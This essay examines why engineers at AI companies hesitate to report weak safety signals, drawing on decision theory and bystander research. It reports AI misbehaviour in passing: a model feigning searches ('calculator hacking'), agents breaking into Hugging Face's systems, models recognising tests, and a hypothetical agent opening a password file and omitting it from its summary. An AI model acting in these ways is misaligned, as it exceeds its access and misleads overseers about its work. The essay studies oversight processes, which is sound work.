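# Why engineers wait for proof before reporting AI safety concerns

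## What a safety concern looks like before there is proof

People who build and test AI systems often suspect a fault before they can demonstrate it. For example, a tester reading the record of what a system did may find a step that makes no sense and be unable to make it happen again. Such an observation is a weak signal, meaning that it suggests a problem without proving that one exists. Hard evidence is a result that others can reproduce or measure. Hours or months can pass between a weak signal and hard evidence, and during that time the person who noticed the signal has to decide whether to tell anyone.

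Governments face a larger version of the same choice, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. An engineer facing this choice also has her own job and reputation at stake.

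### From noticing to deciding

A concern goes through four steps before it changes anything:

1. Someone notices something and takes it for a possible problem.
2. That person tells someone: a colleague, a manager, a safety team.
3. Whoever receives the report does the triage, the first sorting that settles which reports to investigate and how urgently.
4. A person with the authority to investigate, pause or stop the work decides what to do.

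Getting the concern to that last person is called escalation, and it can be delayed at any step. The tester may skim 200 records and file the odd one as a glitch. She may see that it is odd but wait for a second example before mentioning it. If she does mention it, her report may sit in a queue behind an outage, or reach an executive who asks for more data and lets the release go ahead in the meantime.

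A worker's own reluctance affects only whether a concern is noticed and reported. Even if everyone speaks up the same afternoon, a company can still act months late because of how it handles triage and decision. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access and check these later stages, among other things, by looking at whether staff properly escalate and review the alarms that automated monitors raise. After an accident, a worker's silence and a company's inaction look much alike from outside, because in both cases somebody knew and nothing happened. But they need different remedies, since protecting workers from dismissal does little for a report that a manager read and put aside.

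A person's reporting threshold is how probable a problem must seem before that person reports it. A low threshold leads to more false alarms, which are reports of problems that turn out not to exist. The burden of proof matters most when a decision is made, and it falls either on the people who call the system unsafe or on those who call it safe. If the people who call it unsafe must prove their case, the system is treated as safe when the evidence of a problem is weak.

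### Silence, and where a concern can go

Employee silence means withholding a concern that could matter to the organisation. Its opposite is employee voice. Someone who has noticed nothing is not silent in this sense.

Psychological safety is the belief that one will not be punished or humiliated for raising a question, a concern or a mistake. It is a belief about how a group behaves, so an engineer may trust her manager personally and still expect a bad reaction in a team meeting. Futility is the belief that speaking up will change nothing. Even a company that has never punished anyone can create this belief by leaving reports unanswered. Retaliation is harm done to someone for reporting, and it ranges from dismissal to quiet exclusion from interesting projects. Many workplaces also have an unwritten rule that people should bring solid data or keep quiet.

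Most concerns stay inside the organisation and go to people who can do something about the work. Whistleblowing, in the ordinary sense, means taking a concern to outsiders such as a regulator or a journalist. The distinction is not always clear. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses a company's own board, as well as a designated government body, as a possible recipient of a whistleblower's disclosure. It also points out that a risky act, such as releasing a model without following the company's own safety protocol, may break no law. Disclosures are protected when a law or a company policy forbids retaliation for them, and a law that protects only reports of lawbreaking would not cover such a case. Company policy can protect a wider range of reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's promise that employees can report concerns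 about its AI safety framework anonymously and with protection from retaliation.

### What there is to go on

Many current concerns are about AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks over many steps. There are several kinds of evidence about these agents, and they differ a good deal in what they can establish.

- **A transcript** is the record of one run, from the instruction to the final answer. It establishes that something happened once and gives no idea of how often.
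- **Written reasoning** is the text that many models produce before they act. It can reveal why the agent did what it did, as long as the text is an honest guide to the model's decisions, which may not last as models change.
- **A rate** comes from running the same task many times and counting.
- **A benchmark score** is an average over a standard set of tasks. It allows comparison between models and can bury a rare disaster.
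- **Internal measurements** use the numbers a model computes while it works. They require access to the model itself.
- **Logs of real use**, with monitor alarms and incident reports, are closest to what everyone wants to know. The developer holds them, and perhaps only a few teams within the developer.

A concern usually starts with a transcript or an alarm. The person who would have to stop a release will want to know how often the problem happens and what causes it, and to see some sign of it in real use. Gathering that evidence is slow for reasons that have little to do with anyone's courage.

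### Why proof arrives late

An agent may do the same task differently each time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents in twelve configurations, running each one ten times on 500 software-repair tasks with identical settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten passes was used. Setting the temperature (the control for randomness in the model's choice of words) to zero did not help, since the system that runs the model adds small variations of its own. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the small differences grew into different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five.

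Those figures count successful repairs by open models, not dangerous acts by the strongest systems. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested models closer to the current frontier, 15 commercial ones released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times and found that even recent models were inconsistent in whether they succeeded. They deliberately left safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. Inconsistency may itself be a weak signal. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) compared 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks. Agents got 90.2% right where their choice and order of tools stayed stable, and 61.2% where these varied. The benchmark is small and the work of one independent researcher,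 so the exact gap should not carry much weight.

A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this gap as persistent, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that changing only the format of a test can shift measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow the gap in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off before a reply, let the unreleased model write the reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Their forecasts generally came within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.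 They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many, mostly because the test setup differed from the live system. The team had privileged access to the company's traffic, so an engineer with two strange transcripts should expect her estimate of the real rate to be less accurate than theirs.

Proof is even harder to get when failures are rare. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%). Some failures may surface only when an agent works for days, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) predicts that observing these reliably can take many such runs. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reconstructs an incident that year in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face.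 It concludes that today's slow, labour-intensive testing would probably have missed the behaviours behind the break-in.

Even an arbitrarily long period of observation may miss some kinds of failure. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) ask when a developer can reasonably stop testing. They start with the Good-Turing estimate, an old statistical method that estimates the chance of seeing a new kind of failure on the next run by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If five kinds have each appeared once in 200 runs, the estimated chance is about 2.5%. Their own method turns this idea into an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop when the limit falls below a chosen level. The limit applies to the test programme as a whole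 and doesn't settle whether a particular oddity is a fault.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally separate test prompts from ordinary ones. A simple classifier trained on their internal activity scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of a model to judge whether a record came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled 98.9 to 100% of the records in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations, relying largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

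How much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are in a test, it has little effect on what they do. The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment, a judgement of whether a model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions, because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. So the doubt has practical consequences, however large or small the effect on behaviour. When someone raises a concern about a bad result, a colleague can dismiss it as an artefact of an artificial setting, and a good result is less reassuring than it should be.

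Finally, the person who notices a possible problem may be unable to see the records that would show whether it is real. Developers don't share production logs or their models' raw reasoning. The missing reasoning may not matter much. When Williams and colleagues withheld it in a trial on public chat data, the average forecast error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be chance. Missing logs are a bigger problem. According to Charnock and colleagues, even the investigators OpenAI invited in after the Hugging Face break-in could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An ordinary employee outside the relevant team may have even less access.

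### Two runs in two hundred

In a hypothetical case, a tester at an AI company has run a new coding agent 200 times on routine repair tasks. In two of the runs, the agent opened a file of passwords outside its working folder. Both times it finished the repair without using the passwords, but did not mention the file in its closing summary. She has since repeated those two tasks 50 times each, and the agent has not done it again. Release is ten days away, and colleagues across the company already use the agent in about 5,000 sessions a day.

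Her 1% estimate is uncertain. With 2 cases in 200, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.12% to 3.6%. Her failure to reproduce the behaviour is also weaker evidence than it feels. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 further runs will show no cases (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). She has both transcripts and the exact version of the agent, but she doesn't know whether a mistake in the test setup put the file where the agent would find it. She also doesn't know whether the agent does the same thing in her colleagues' sessions, because another team holds those logs.

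To prove a fault she would want roughly the following. Her computing allowance covers 120 runs a day.

| What she needs | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing it again, if the true rate is 1% | 299 | 2.5 days |
| The same, if the true rate is 0.12% | about 2,500 | 3 weeks |
| A test of a suspected cause: an 80% chance of detecting that removing it halves a 1% rate | about 9,400 | 11 weeks |
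| A search of the logs of real use | none | an afternoon, for someone with access |

Meanwhile, colleagues keep using the agent. If it behaves in their sessions as it did in her tests, which is far from certain, a rate of 1% means it opens files it has no reason to open in 50 sessions a day. The low and high ends of her interval give 6 and about 180. Nobody knows whether it will ever use what it finds in those files. If the rate is 0.12%, the release comes eleven days before she will have done enough runs to have a good chance of seeing the behavior a third time.

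If she waits and the behaviour is real but rare, the agent goes out to customers while she is still counting, and nobody else in the company knows about it. She could instead send a short message the same day with the two transcripts and a summary: "2 of 200, not seen in 100 repeats, cause unknown." A colleague with access could then search the logs for that kind of file. He may find that the test setup had copied the passwords to the wrong place and that no real session shows anything similar, in which case the false alarm has taken an afternoon. If he finds forty similar sessions from the past week, she has her proof without another run. The message may also sit in someone's queue until after the release, but then the delay is in triage, not in her reporting.

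## When a doubt is worth reporting: the models

The tester with two odd runs in two hundred can decide whether to send her message without knowing whether the agent is faulty. She needs a rough probability that it is, and a rough sense of how bad each possible mistake would be. Simple decision theory turns these into a reporting threshold. It also shows how an employee and her employer can reasonably want different responses to the same doubt.

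### The formula

Let p be the probability that the problem is real. If it is real, an early report saves the loss L. If it isn't, the report costs C, which is mostly the time colleagues spend finding nothing. Silence counts as zero. On average, a report is worth making when

pL > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to a threshold of

p* = C / (C + L)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to C. It is 50% if L and C are equal, 10% if L is nine times C, and 1% if L is 99 times C.

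Doctors use the same formula to decide how probable a disease must be before they treat it. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits the idea to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer, and also applies it to referring a patient to a higher level of care, which is much like escalation. The thresholds vary a lot. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

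Some evidence suggests that people decide this way. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases of a blood clot in the lung and of leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat as the benefit of treatment shrank relative to its harm, as the formula predicts. But a model that combines calculation with anticipated regret fitted their choices best, even though the instructions had stated the calculated threshold for the basic version of each case. The physicians could regret failing to help or regret doing needless harm. A tester probably doesn't weigh her two possible regrets equally either, because others would know that she raised a false alarm but usually wouldn't know that she stayed silent.

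### Two thresholds for one doubt

Suppose the company loses 2,000 working hours after release to a fault that nobody catches, and checking a report takes 20. An early report of a real fault saves 1,980 hours, because someone still has to check it. The company's threshold, the probability of a real fault above which a report is worth checking, is 20 / (20 + 1,980), or 1%.

The employee doesn't spend or save those hours herself. She gets some credit if she is right and some embarrassment if she is wrong. If the two are equal, her threshold for reporting is 50%. If sceptical colleagues make the embarrassment three times as large as the credit, her threshold is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%.

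| Whose costs count | Cost of a false alarm | Gain if the problem is real | Threshold | Average result of reporting a 5% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 20 hours | 1,980 hours | 1% | +80 hours |
| The employee | 1 unit | 1 unit | 50% | −0.9 units |
| The employee, with sceptical colleagues | 3 units | 1 unit | 75% | −2.8 units |

So a 5% suspicion is well worth reporting from the company's point of view but not from hers. She will want more evidence first, and the scepticism triples how strong it has to be. To get from 5% to 50%, she needs evidence that is 19 times more likely if the fault is real than if it isn't. To get to 75%, she needs evidence that is 57 times more likely. She may see her waiting as professional rigour, and an observer may call it timidity, but the formula explains it without assuming either.

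The table leaves out harm to people outside the company. An engineer who cares what the agent does to customers has a lower threshold than her career alone would give her. The company's 1% is based only on its own hours. If the same fault also took 18,000 hours from people outside the company, the threshold based on everyone's hours would be 0.1%.

### What is lost when weak signals stay apart

When engineers keep their suspicions to themselves, no one can combine the evidence. Suppose 1% of new agents have a certain fault, so the odds are 1 to 99. An engineer sees something that is five times likelier if the fault is there. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies the odds by five and gets 5 to 99, or about 5%, so she still thinks the agent is probably fine. If three engineers independently see evidence this strong and share it, the odds become 1 × 5 × 5 × 5 to 99, or 125 to 99, which is about 56%.

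One observation was enough to justify a 20-hour check of the agent, but pooling matters because bigger steps have higher thresholds. If delaying the release uses up 1,000 hours and prevents 2,000 hours of damage, the net saving is 1,000 hours and the threshold is 50%. The company should delay the release after three observations.

All this depends on the observations being independent, and they often won't be when people test the same AI system. The three engineers may have read the same transcript, or used a test setup with the same misplaced file. To see how much this matters, suppose each engineer sees the sign half the time if the fault exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't, and that there is some chance their three observations are really the same one.

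| Chance that the three observations share one source | Probability of a fault after all three |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 100% | 5% |

The fall is steep because three independent false signs are so rare (1 in 1,000) that a shared mistake is a likelier explanation even when its chance is small. Whoever collects the reports therefore needs to ask where each one came from as well as count them. They should also ask who looked and saw nothing. With the same numbers, if one engineer sees a sign and two colleagues look and see none, the probability drops to about 1.5%.

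Reports can also arrive together because people wait until they expect others to report. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models people deciding whether to accuse a superior who may have abused them. When the punishment is large compared with what the abuser gains, each potential accuser is more willing to report if she expects others to. This coordination can make the reports almost uninformative. Pei and Strulovici propose a smaller punishment as one remedy. Only part of the argument applies to faulty AI agents, because they don't choose their victims as an abuser does. But if testers report only when they expect support, three reports may mostly show that the testers have been talking to one another. Information escrows, which hold a report until a matching one arrives, face the same problem.

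### When several people have noticed

Suppose now that everyone knows the problem is real and a single report is enough to get it fixed. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game. Each of N people gains b if anyone reports, and whoever reports loses c, which is smaller than b. A person alone would always report. In a group, each person would rather someone else did it, and if they all leave it to others, nobody gains b.

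The usual solution assumes that everyone behaves alike and stays silent with some probability q. Reporting brings b − c for certain. Silence brings b unless the other N − 1 people are silent too. People are willing to do either only if the two are worth the same:

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), so q^(N−1) = c/b

The chance that nobody reports is q^N, which is (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If reporting costs a fifth of what it gains each person, the results are:

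| People who noticed | Chance that a given person reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| Very many | close to 0% | close to 20% |

Adding witnesses raises the chance that no one acts, up to a limit of c/b. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that this chance still rises with group size when several people can volunteer but only one has to do the work. Lowering the cost of volunteering, c, helps. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Kwak, Lees and colleagues, 2020) uses the same equation in a simulation of 100 people leaving a room, 15 of them injured. In the runs shown, volunteers rescued everyone when c/b was 0.1 and left some people behind when it was 0.2.

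Experiments match only half of this prediction. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but that larger groups typically don't fail more often. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) even found that the share of groups with no volunteer fell as the groups grew.

In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) suggests why. He had 80 people play a game in which a "victim" lost a point every second until a bystander gave up four points to stop the loss. When a bystander was alone, 60.7% helped at once. This fell to 17.9% with two bystanders and 11.1% with four, mostly because people waited some seconds, hoping somebody else would help. Yet victims got help in 75% of cases with one bystander, 92.9% with two and 98.2% with four. About 30% of the participants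 never helped anyone, and a larger group was less likely to consist only of such people. The standard solution doesn't predict this because it treats everyone as identical.

In a real workplace the effect of group size may be weaker still. For *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (2025), Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter hired more than 2,000 people online to rate comments for hate speech. They then asked for one volunteer per team to do another round, with a bonus for the whole team if anyone agreed. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. When the researchers told other workers that the extra round served no purpose beyond the money, volunteering did depend on team size. People who report a safety problem presumably think it matters, so they may behave more like the first group.

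But the people in these studies knew that someone was needed. Campos-Mercade deliberately made the victim's loss visible to everyone, so that nobody had to fear misjudging the situation or look to the others for clues. An engineer with a weak signal does both, like the people in a famous experiment who sat in a room filling with smoke. *Volunteer's Uncertainty Dilemma* (Friehe and Tabbach, 2018) shows that doubt about whether there is any danger can lead to tragic outcomes even when nobody has a reason to leave the work to others. So free-riding is probably a smaller part of the problem than Diekmann's formula implies. Uncertainty does more to keep people quiet, partly through what they conclude from each other's behaviour.

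### Approvals that copy each other

An information cascade begins when it makes sense for someone to follow the people before her regardless of her own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who choose one after another. Each has a private impression that is more likely to be right than wrong, and can see what earlier people chose but not why.

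Take a release that several reviewers approve or reject in turn, starting from even odds and with both kinds of mistake equally bad.

1. The first reviewer has nothing else to go on and follows her own impression.
2. The second can work out what the first one's impression was. If his agrees, he does the same. If it conflicts, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If both have approved, the third reviewer should approve even if her own impression is bad, because two approvals are better evidence than one bad impression.
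4. The fourth reviewer can tell that the third would have approved in any case and learns nothing from her. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

If the system is faulty and each impression is right 70% of the time, their formula gives a 25% chance that the reviewers settle on approval. At 80% accuracy the chance is still 14%. Adding reviewers barely changes this, since the later ones contribute nothing. If ten reviewers with 70% accuracy shared their impressions and decided by majority vote, they would wrongly approve about 10% of the time. With twenty reviewers, that would fall to about 3%.

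Even odds of a fault are also a high starting estimate for an AI company, where most people initially assume that the system works. In the earlier example, the prior is 1%, the observation is five times as likely if there is a fault, and reviewers object only above 50%. The first reviewer reaches about 5% and approves. Everyone else approves too, and none of the approvals contains any information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review of this research by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, says that a cascade can block learning completely.

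The people in the 1992 model aren't afraid of anyone and don't want to fit in, which makes it a useful warning for a tester who thinks a dozen colleagues would have said something by now. Their silence may rest on what one or two people saw. Because so little evidence supports this kind of agreement, a small amount of new public information can reverse it. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a version in which people see each other's private information as well as their choices. In that version, everyone can see a contrary observation even if the person who made it goes along with the group, and enough such observations eventually change the decision. In practice, a reviewer who approves but writes "two odd runs, cause unknown" gives the next reviewer an observation to consider alongside the approval.

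### When acting on a report exposes the reporter

A company that promises to act on every report, hoping to encourage more, can end up with fewer. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a situation in which someone in charge uses a monitor's messages to decide when to intervene against a misbehaving agent (here a person, not an AI system). Nobody can verify the messages, and the agent can threaten to punish the monitor if an intervention follows. If interventions come only after reports, the agent can infer from any intervention that the monitor reported, so the threat works and the monitor stays quiet.

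Their answer is to make the company's response depend on the reports without following them exactly. For example, a team leader who wants his launch to go ahead thinks there is a 10% chance that his only tester will report a problem. If the company investigates after every report and never otherwise, an investigation proves that she reported one. If it investigates 80% of reported teams and 20% of the others, an investigation raises his estimate only to about 31%, so she can plausibly deny it. The drawback is that the company ignores one report in five and spends time investigating teams that nobody reported.

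The paper also explains why a company can't measure its problems just by counting reports. People choose whether to send them, so a month with few reports may mean that there are few problems or that the threats are keeping people silent. The paper shows that someone can still learn from unverifiable reports by varying the policy, provided the analysis allows for how people change what they report in response. The model fits best where one identifiable person would suffer from an investigation and knows who could have asked for it. It fits less well where a tester's whole team shares her doubts and would welcome a check.

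### The case for waiting

In the calculations so far, reporting early has been the better choice, at least for the company, but there are also serious arguments for waiting. Investigators have limited time, and every doubtful report takes some of it from a better one. If most reports come to nothing, people stop reading them carefully, which is called alarm fatigue. The threshold formula also assumes that the choice is to report now or never. Djulbegovic and colleagues wrote their medical cases so that no further tests were available, but a software tester can often run more, which may improve her report and save everybody's time.

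If engineers file twenty reports, each with a 5% chance of being right, on average one of them is right. The company saves 1,980 hours on that one and loses 380 on the nineteen false alarms, a net gain of 1,600. But about 36% of the time, none of the twenty is right (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). The investigators then spend 400 hours finding nothing, and the managers conclude that people report too much.

The gain is smaller when investigators' time is limited. One investigator working 40 hours a week gets through two reports a week, so she needs ten weeks for all twenty. If the release is four weeks away and finding a problem after that saves nothing, she reaches eight reports in time and the average gain is 640 hours. The company would gain nothing if all twenty people kept their 5% suspicions to themselves. If some suspicions are stronger than others, she should start with the strongest, but she can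 only do that if people report them.

Carelessness is a bigger threat. Investigators who are tired of false alarms may overlook real faults among the twenty weak reports, but they would have to miss four out of five such faults before the checks took more time than they saved. The margin is much thinner if the fatigue spreads to other reports. Suppose the twenty weak reports cause the staff to miss one solid report. The company then loses 1,980 hours to gain 1,600. This is the strongest argument for a high threshold under these assumptions, but it is also an argument for a quick first look at each report. If half an hour per report were enough to throw out half of the false alarms and keep the real one, the company would spend 10 hours and save 190.

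Waiting for better information is also worthwhile in some cases. Suppose another week of testing would settle the matter and take no extra work. If the tester's suspicion is 5%, waiting saves the company 19 hours on average (95% of 20). But if the fault is real, the delay lets some of the damage happen. The two balance when a week's delay would do 380 hours of damage, since 5% of 380 is 19. So she should wait if the delay would lose less than about a fifth of the 1,980 hours at stake. If the tests take ten hours of her time, the limit drops to 180 hours. If her suspicion is 20% and the tests take no extra work, it is 80 hours. Waiting makes the most sense when the suspicion is faint and the problem does its damage slowly, and the least sense just before a release.

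A week of testing rarely resolves a doubt so completely. The case for waiting also assumes that the person with the doubt is best placed to resolve it. When someone else holds the relevant records, as with the logs in the tester's case, the person with the doubt gets better information by reporting it.

### What nobody has measured

The hours and units in these examples are invented, and some of the conclusions depend on them. If a missed fault took up 220 hours instead of 2,000, an early report would save 200 hours, the company's threshold would rise to 9%, and a 5% suspicion would no longer justify a 20-hour check. For a fault that could do serious harm outside the company, the threshold is so low that the argument about wasted hours hardly matters. Nobody has published figures showing what share of AI companies' weak signals falls into each of these cases.

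The time lost to a false alarm is the easiest input to measure, since a company could log the hours each check takes. The share of weak signals that turn out to be real is harder, because company records contain only the ones people reported. There are no good estimates of how often testers' observations share a source, or of how much attention a false alarm takes from the next report. The 1-to-1 and 3-to-1 ratios of personal loss to credit are also guesses. Medical researchers have started to estimate clinicians' thresholds by asking them how they weigh the possible harms, as in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, and someone could ask engineers similar questions.

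## Experiments on doubt, silent colleagues and reporting

In the models, a person's reporting threshold depends on what she stands to gain or lose. Experiments can test whether it also depends on the people around her, such as a colleague who looks unconcerned or a boss who dislikes questions. The researcher randomly assigns participants to conditions that differ in only one of these factors, so a difference in reporting comes either from that factor or from chance. Most participants have been students, and none of the experiments below tested people who build AI systems.

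### A room filling with smoke

Latané and Darley published the best-known of these experiments in 1968, in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Male students at Columbia University were filling in a questionnaire when smoke began to come through a vent in the wall. The researchers waited up to six minutes to see whether anyone would leave the room to report it.

- Of 24 students who were alone, 18 reported the smoke (75%). Half of the 24 had done so within two minutes of noticing it.
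- Ten students sat with two strangers who were working for the researchers and had instructions to ignore the smoke. One of the ten reported it.
- In eight groups of three ordinary participants, somebody reported it in three groups (38%).

If each person in the groups of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student who was alone, somebody would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). The samples are small, but the actual rate was too far below that for chance to be a plausible explanation.

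In interviews afterwards, the students who had stayed put said they had decided that it wasn't a fire. Some had taken the smoke for steam or for vapour from the air conditioning. Many of them had therefore talked themselves out of their concern rather than withheld it. A tester can dismiss an odd transcript in the same way if the colleagues who saw it carry on working.

The students in the groups may also have hoped that somebody else would go. Darley and Latané studied that motive separately in an experiment from the same year, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Each participant sat alone and talked to other students over an intercom until one of them seemed to have an epileptic seizure. Some participants believed that nobody else could hear it, and others believed that one or four more people could. The other voices were recordings, and participants could not tell how anyone else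 was reacting.

| People who could hear the seizure | Participants who reported it before it ended | Chance that somebody reports it, if everyone behaves like the participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

The last column is calculated because each session had only one real participant. In this experiment, each person in a larger group was less likely to help, but the greater number of possible helpers almost exactly offset this. People in larger groups also took longer to act. In the smoke experiment, where people could see each other, the chance that anyone reported fell by half. This fits the idea that seeing others stay calm discourages people more than hoping that someone else will act, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two emergencies differ in other ways.

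Stalder (2008) corrected an error in an early review of this research and similarly found that larger groups were more likely to provide help when bystanders were apart but knew of each other. Colleagues who each receive the same alarm on their own screens are in roughly that position. A release meeting where nobody looks worried is more like the smoke-filled room experiment.

### When the danger is obvious

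People are less likely to help when others are present, which psychologists call the bystander effect. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. This is roughly equivalent to a drop from 50% of people helping when alone to about 36% helping with others present.

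The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency as real more quickly and clearly, and that the alarm they feel pushes them to act. In an earlier experiment by Fischer and three others, described in the magazine The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of those who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who had another supposed participant beside them. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

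The bystander effect was weaker when the danger was unambiguous, when an attacker was present, and when helping risked injury. A typical software concern is ambiguous, involves no attacker in the room, and exposes the person who raises it to embarrassment or career damage rather than injury. The effect was also weaker among people who knew each other, as coworkers do. But Fischer and colleagues attribute this to the physical support that bystanders can give each other, which is of little use to someone questioning a test result.

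Surveillance footage shows that bystanders usually intervene in public conflicts, which challenges the common lesson that crowds do nothing. *Would I be Helped*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined 219 clips from Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander stepped in to calm the conflict or help the victim. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by about 1.1, so ten more people would multiply them by about 2.6.

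Even so, most bystanders did nothing. In an average clip, fewer than four of about 16 bystanders intervened. Philpot and colleagues say their study doesn't test the bystander effect, because it doesn't compare people in a crowd with people who are alone. A victim can be fairly safe among mostly passive people if the crowd is big enough.

Their figure depends partly on what counts as intervening. A calming gesture was enough, which may make the rate look high, but the clips had no sound, so the count left out everyone who only shouted. Earlier studies based on police files found that a bystander had intervened in anywhere from 10.8% to 73.8% of cases. Philpot and colleagues think these methods missed a lot. Their own clips came from city centres full of bars, where many bystanders may have been drinking.

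A fight in the street is also much easier to recognise than a fault in an AI system. The camera operators started recording when they saw signs of anger from a distance, and everyone nearby could see the same thing. Similarly, when a service goes down and every engineer in the company sees it, somebody probably acts. But perhaps only one person has read the transcript in which an agent opened a file of passwords. She can't rely on fifteen other witnesses, and even if she forwards the transcript to colleagues, they may react as the students did to the smoke.

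### What one ally changes

Solomon Asch tested whether people who can see the right answer still give it when everyone around them gives a wrong one. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes groups of seven to nine male students who compared the lengths of lines and announced their answers aloud. All but one student in each group were working with Asch, and they gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. People who do this task without pressure are wrong less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students Asch tested agreed with the wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices, though about a quarter of them never did.

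Students made more errors as the number of opponents rose to three, but adding more made little difference. They made errors 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two, 31.8% against three and 31.2% against 15.

Students made only a quarter as many errors when one other person in the group gave correct answers. They liked this person and said he gave them confidence, but denied that he was the reason they answered independently.

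Even a dissenter who was wrong reduced errors. In one version, the group gave a moderately wrong answer and a single dissenter, who also disagreed with the student, gave a worse one. Errors dropped to 9%, about the same as with a truthful ally. When the dissenter's answer was wrong but closer to the truth than the group's, errors fell by only about a third. Breaking the group's agreement seems to help in itself. So a tester might find it easier to speak up after a colleague offers a different explanation of the same transcript, even one she thinks is mistaken.

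Asch also tested what happened when students lost an ally. While the ally answered correctly for six rounds, 18 of 27 students remained completely independent. When the ally then joined the majority, their errors rose to about the level of students who had never had an ally. In another version, the ally left for an appointment, and errors rose less. Similarly, a colleague who shares a doubt in private and then approves the release in the meeting may leave the doubter no better off than if he had never agreed with her. A colleague who moves to another team probably does less damage.

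It is uncertain how much of this applies to technical disputes, mainly because Asch's question had an obvious answer. Most of the pressure on his students was social, although some did conclude "I am wrong, they are right." When three experienced colleagues tell a tester that a result is an artefact of the test setup, their opinion is evidence, and she may be right to change her mind. Conformity and good judgement can therefore look the same from the outside. Models of information cascades show how people can go wrong by treating others' opinions as evidence, even without any social pressure. According to *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Lalancette and Standing later got mixed results with a more ambiguous task than comparing lines.

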